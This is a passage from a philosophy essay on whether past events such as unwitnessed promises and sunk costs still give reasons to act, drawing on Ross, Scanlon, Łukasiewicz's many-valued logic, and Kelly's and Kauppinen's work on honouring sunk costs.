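Other utilitarians put more weight on the expectations that promises create. In *Promising, Expecting, and Utility*, Narveson (1971) emphasises *reasonable* expectations to defend the utilitarian account of promising, which he admits had long been considered discredited.

Requiring the expectation to be reasonable helps with another of Ross's cases. A foreigner who claims to understand English perfectly mishears someone and thinks he has received a promise. He will be as disappointed as a real promisee if the act doesn't happen, but the speaker doesn't have the duty that a promise would create. A defender of Narveson's account can answer that the foreigner's expectation isn't reasonable because it rests on his own mistake. This answer doesn't extend to the desert island case, because the dying friend's expectation was reasonable but he is no longer alive to be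 disappointed.

Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, argues that the most plausible utilitarian account of promising is based on assurance, and compares it with a principle of T. M. Scanlon's. Scanlon's principle is roughly that if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want this assurance, and you both understand this, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. Scanlon argues that nobody looking for fair rules could reasonably reject this principle, while utilitarians accept something like it because assurance makes people better off.

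The two defences lead to different conclusions in the island case. Scanlon's conditions concern what happened when the survivor made the promise, and the dead friend can't release him from it. Under Scanlon's principle, the survivor must therefore still give the money to the club unless he has a special justification. For the utilitarian, the assurance did good by comforting the friend in life, but keeping the promise now adds nothing, so the survivor should have made the promise and should now break it.

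In one of Cholbi's examples, a town needs Cecilia to run for mayor because the only alternative is a corrupt demagogue. If she also promises to run, her supporters can stop worrying and she is less likely to change her mind. A utilitarian should then hold that she has a duty to make the promise as well as to run. But we rarely think that anyone has a duty to make a promise, so Cholbi draws the more general conclusion that utilitarians must either accept many such duties or give up the assurance account, and with it their explanation of why we should keep promises.

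A utilitarian's best reply about the island case is that people are easier to trust if they really do keep their promises, so there is good reason to become someone who would keep even a secret one. But the survivor's trustworthy character had its good effect before his friend died, and it doesn't make the gift to the club any better now. Smart accepts that a useful disposition can lead to a bad act, such as saving Hitler.

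Other utilitarians think it is good for people when their desires come true, even if they never find out. On this view, the survivor has some reason to give to the club, because the friend wanted it, but that reason would be just as strong if the survivor had promised nothing.

| Account | What makes breaking the promise wrong | Does the promise still count once its effects have ended? |
|---|---|---|
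| Smart | the harm that this breach does | no |
| Restricted utilitarianism | it violates a rule that does good when people adopt it | yes, unless the best rule makes an exception |
| Utilitarian assurance | disappointment and loss of trust | no |
| Fulfilled desires | it frustrates a desire | only the desire counts |
| Scanlon's principle | it goes against an assurance without the promisee's consent | yes |
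| Ross | it is a breach of promise | yes |

Restricted utilitarianism needs effects too, but they are the effects of people generally adopting the rule, and this particular promise need not have any.

### Whether the past stays settled

These accounts all assume that the survivor either made a promise or didn't. In "On Determinism", the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz suggested that even this may stop being true. According to *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility* (Simons, 2014), the text began as his inaugural lecture as rector of the University of Warsaw in 1922 and was published in 1961, after his death.

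The lecture is mainly about the future. Łukasiewicz argued that if a prediction of what someone will do is already true today, the person has to do it and isn't free. He therefore denied that every statement is either true or false, and gave statements about undecided future actions a third value, "possible", halfway between falsity (0) and truth (1).

Łukasiewicz thought that only the part of the future already determined by present causes is actual now. He treated the past in the same way, counting a past event as actual now only if it still has effects. Once those effects have run out completely, so that even an omniscient mind couldn't infer the event from the present, we can no longer say that it happened, only that it was possible. He found this comforting because it means that our worst moments of suffering and guilt may one day disappear from reality as well as from memory.

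In his logic, if a statement has the value v, its negation has the value 1 − v. When the effects of the promise have run out, "he promised" has the value ½, so "he didn't promise" does too. An "or" statement takes the higher value of its two parts, so "either he promised or he didn't" also has the value ½ and isn't true. "If he promised, then he promised" is still true, because a conditional is true whenever its second part has at least as high a value as its first.

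If Łukasiewicz were right, there would be no settled fact to care about once an event's effects had ended. A survivor's question about whether he had betrayed his friend would have no answer, and a complete description of the present would leave out nothing real. This would give the first view the metaphysical support that the theorems don't provide.

However, the suggestion covers far fewer facts than that view needs, because Łukasiewicz requires an event to have no remaining effects anywhere. The promise is inert for the survivor, but his memory of it is still an effect. And if the laws of physics are reversible, as in the objection Ngo considered about the thousand-year book, no event's effects ever run out completely.

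The argument from freedom doesn't support the suggestion either. It requires at most that statements about undecided actions aren't true in advance. Łukasiewicz's colleague Tadeusz Kotarbiński had once argued that such a statement may have no truth value before the event and gain one afterwards. Freedom doesn't require the statement to lose that value again.

Before Łukasiewicz gave his lecture, another Polish logician, Stanisław Leśniewski, had argued that truth is timeless. Simons reports that Leśniewski persuaded Kotarbiński. If it is true that the survivor makes a promise on a certain day, it is true at every time, earlier or later. This supports *realism about the past*, the view that what happened is settled whether or not any trace of it remains.

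Realists don't have to think that the past was inevitable. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, points out that King Casimir III of Poland could have had a son to succeed him, and that supposing he did involves no contradiction. But what actually happened remains actual and can't be reversed. Likewise, the survivor could have refused to promise, but that doesn't make it unsettled whether he refused.

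Realism also fits better with what most people think about serious wrongs. If Łukasiewicz were right, a murderer who could remove every effect of a murder would make it no longer true that he had killed the victim. A defender could reply that no murderer can do this, because the victim's absence is itself an effect and changes what happens to other people for a very long time. But if those effects ever run out, Łukasiewicz's view still implies that it will no longer be true that the victim was murdered.

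Defenders can avoid this result by weakening the suggestion. *W stronę Łukasiewicza* ("Towards Łukasiewicz", 2000) reconstructs the logic of the lecture by distinguishing what is true from what is true *today*. One of its four values is "true but not true today". If this value applies to the statement that the survivor made a promise whose effects have run out, the promise is no longer part of the present, but it is still true that the survivor made it, so there is still a fact to care about.

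### Acting so that the past was not in vain

Even if the past is settled, it may give us no reason to act. Economics textbooks teach that we should ignore *sunk costs*, the money, time or effort that we can no longer recover. The underlying idea is that past events matter only insofar as they affect future outcomes, which Kauppinen (2020) calls the Principle of Future Exclusivity in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. This principle is close to the premise that what is enough for prediction should be enough for choice.

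In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly challenges the view that honouring sunk costs is irrational. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he argues that if other people have made great sacrifices for something valuable, one may prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. Although we can't change what they did, we can still affect whether it achieved anything. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) adds that Kelly is less concerned with defending the honouring of sunk costs than with defending some of the acts usually described that way.

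Suppose a trustee can either finish a bridge, which would be worth 2 from now on, or start a ferry, which would be worth 3. Ten workers may have died laying the bridge's foundations. The foundations are the same whether or not they died, and only the trustee remembers which happened. Each death counts as a loss of 1. If the trustee wants the deaths not to have been in vain, finishing the bridge makes up for 0.2 of each loss.

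| What the trustee remembers and wants | Finish the bridge | Start the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 2 | 3 |
| Ten deaths, which the trustee only mourns | −8 | −7 |
| Ten deaths, which the trustee wants not to have been in vain | −6 | −7 |

Mourning lowers both values by 10, so it is a separable concern and the ferry is still better. Wanting the deaths not to have been in vain adds 2 to the bridge alone and reverses the ranking. This concern interacts with the choice, so the trustee has to remember the deaths. Relatedly, Doody observes in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that honouring sunk costs appears to violate an axiom requiring a choice to be the same as if the decision had begun at that moment, with no past.

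The most serious objection is that this kind of concern can justify ever greater losses. People sometimes defend an unwinnable war by arguing that otherwise the fallen will have died in vain. Suppose one more worker will die finishing the bridge. The trustee then values the bridge at 2 − 11 + 2.2 = −6.8 and the ferry at −7, so continues with the bridge. If the worker dies and finishing the bridge turns out to require another death, the values are −7.6 for the bridge and −8 for the ferry. The bridge was ahead by 0.2 before the death and is ahead by 0.4 after it, so each failure strengthens the case for continuing. Someone who considered only the future would have chosen the ferry at the start.

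Kelly's defenders can point out that the trustee would also have stopped if the forecast had been right. If the trustee had expected two further deaths from the beginning, the bridge would have been worth −7.6 and the ferry −7. The trustee goes wrong by repeatedly underestimating how many more people will die, which is a mistake about the future. But people who have invested in a project often underestimate its costs, and a concern for past sacrifices makes that mistake more harmful.

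Kauppinen accepts part of the economists' case. Suppose you paid $120 to see one band and then get a free ticket for the same night to see a band you like better. Going to the first concert won't make your purchase a better investment, so you should ignore the money. Decision theory alone can't explain this, because it allows you to prefer "seeing the first band and using my ticket" to "seeing the second and wasting it". Shah's utility functions over trajectories raised the same problem. Kauppinen concludes that a rational preference must also respond to some real difference in value. A past investment is truly sunk only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you.

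By this test some past efforts aren't sunk. In one of Kauppinen's examples, Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can work for a charity that helps immigrants or for one that helps young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would do equally well and be equally happy in either. Kauppinen thinks that Jerry still has some reason to choose the second, because doing so would give his own struggles a purpose. The reason remains even if both jobs come with a pill that makes him forget his past, so it can't depend on how he will feel.

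Someone who thinks that only the future matters can reply that Jerry's choice changes how we describe his past without making it any better. Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, nobody could have known that the events of that year were the beginning of the Thirty Years War, because this depended on what happened later. Later events can clearly change what is true of earlier ones in this way, but they may not change how good or bad the earlier ones were. Kauppinen answers that people pursue aims over many years, and that part of what is good for them is how well their efforts contribute to those aims.

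This answer fits Jerry better than the trustee. The trustee didn't lay the foundations and can't do anything more for the workers' lives unless something can still be good for people after they die. The same difficulty arises with Ross's dying man, but Ross avoids it by basing the duty on what the promiser owes, so he doesn't have to show that keeping the promise benefits the dead.

Doody defends honouring sunk costs without claiming that we can redeem the past. If you bought an opera ticket and no longer feel like going, staying at home reveals that you would have done better not to buy it. People want to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about their choices, and Doody thinks this desire is reasonable because we depend on others who prefer reliable partners. He compares it to our taste for sweet things, which persists even when they have no calories. But a convincing story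 is enough to satisfy this desire, whereas the trustee who wants the workers' deaths not to have been in vain wouldn't be satisfied by a forged record of a bridge that nobody had finished.
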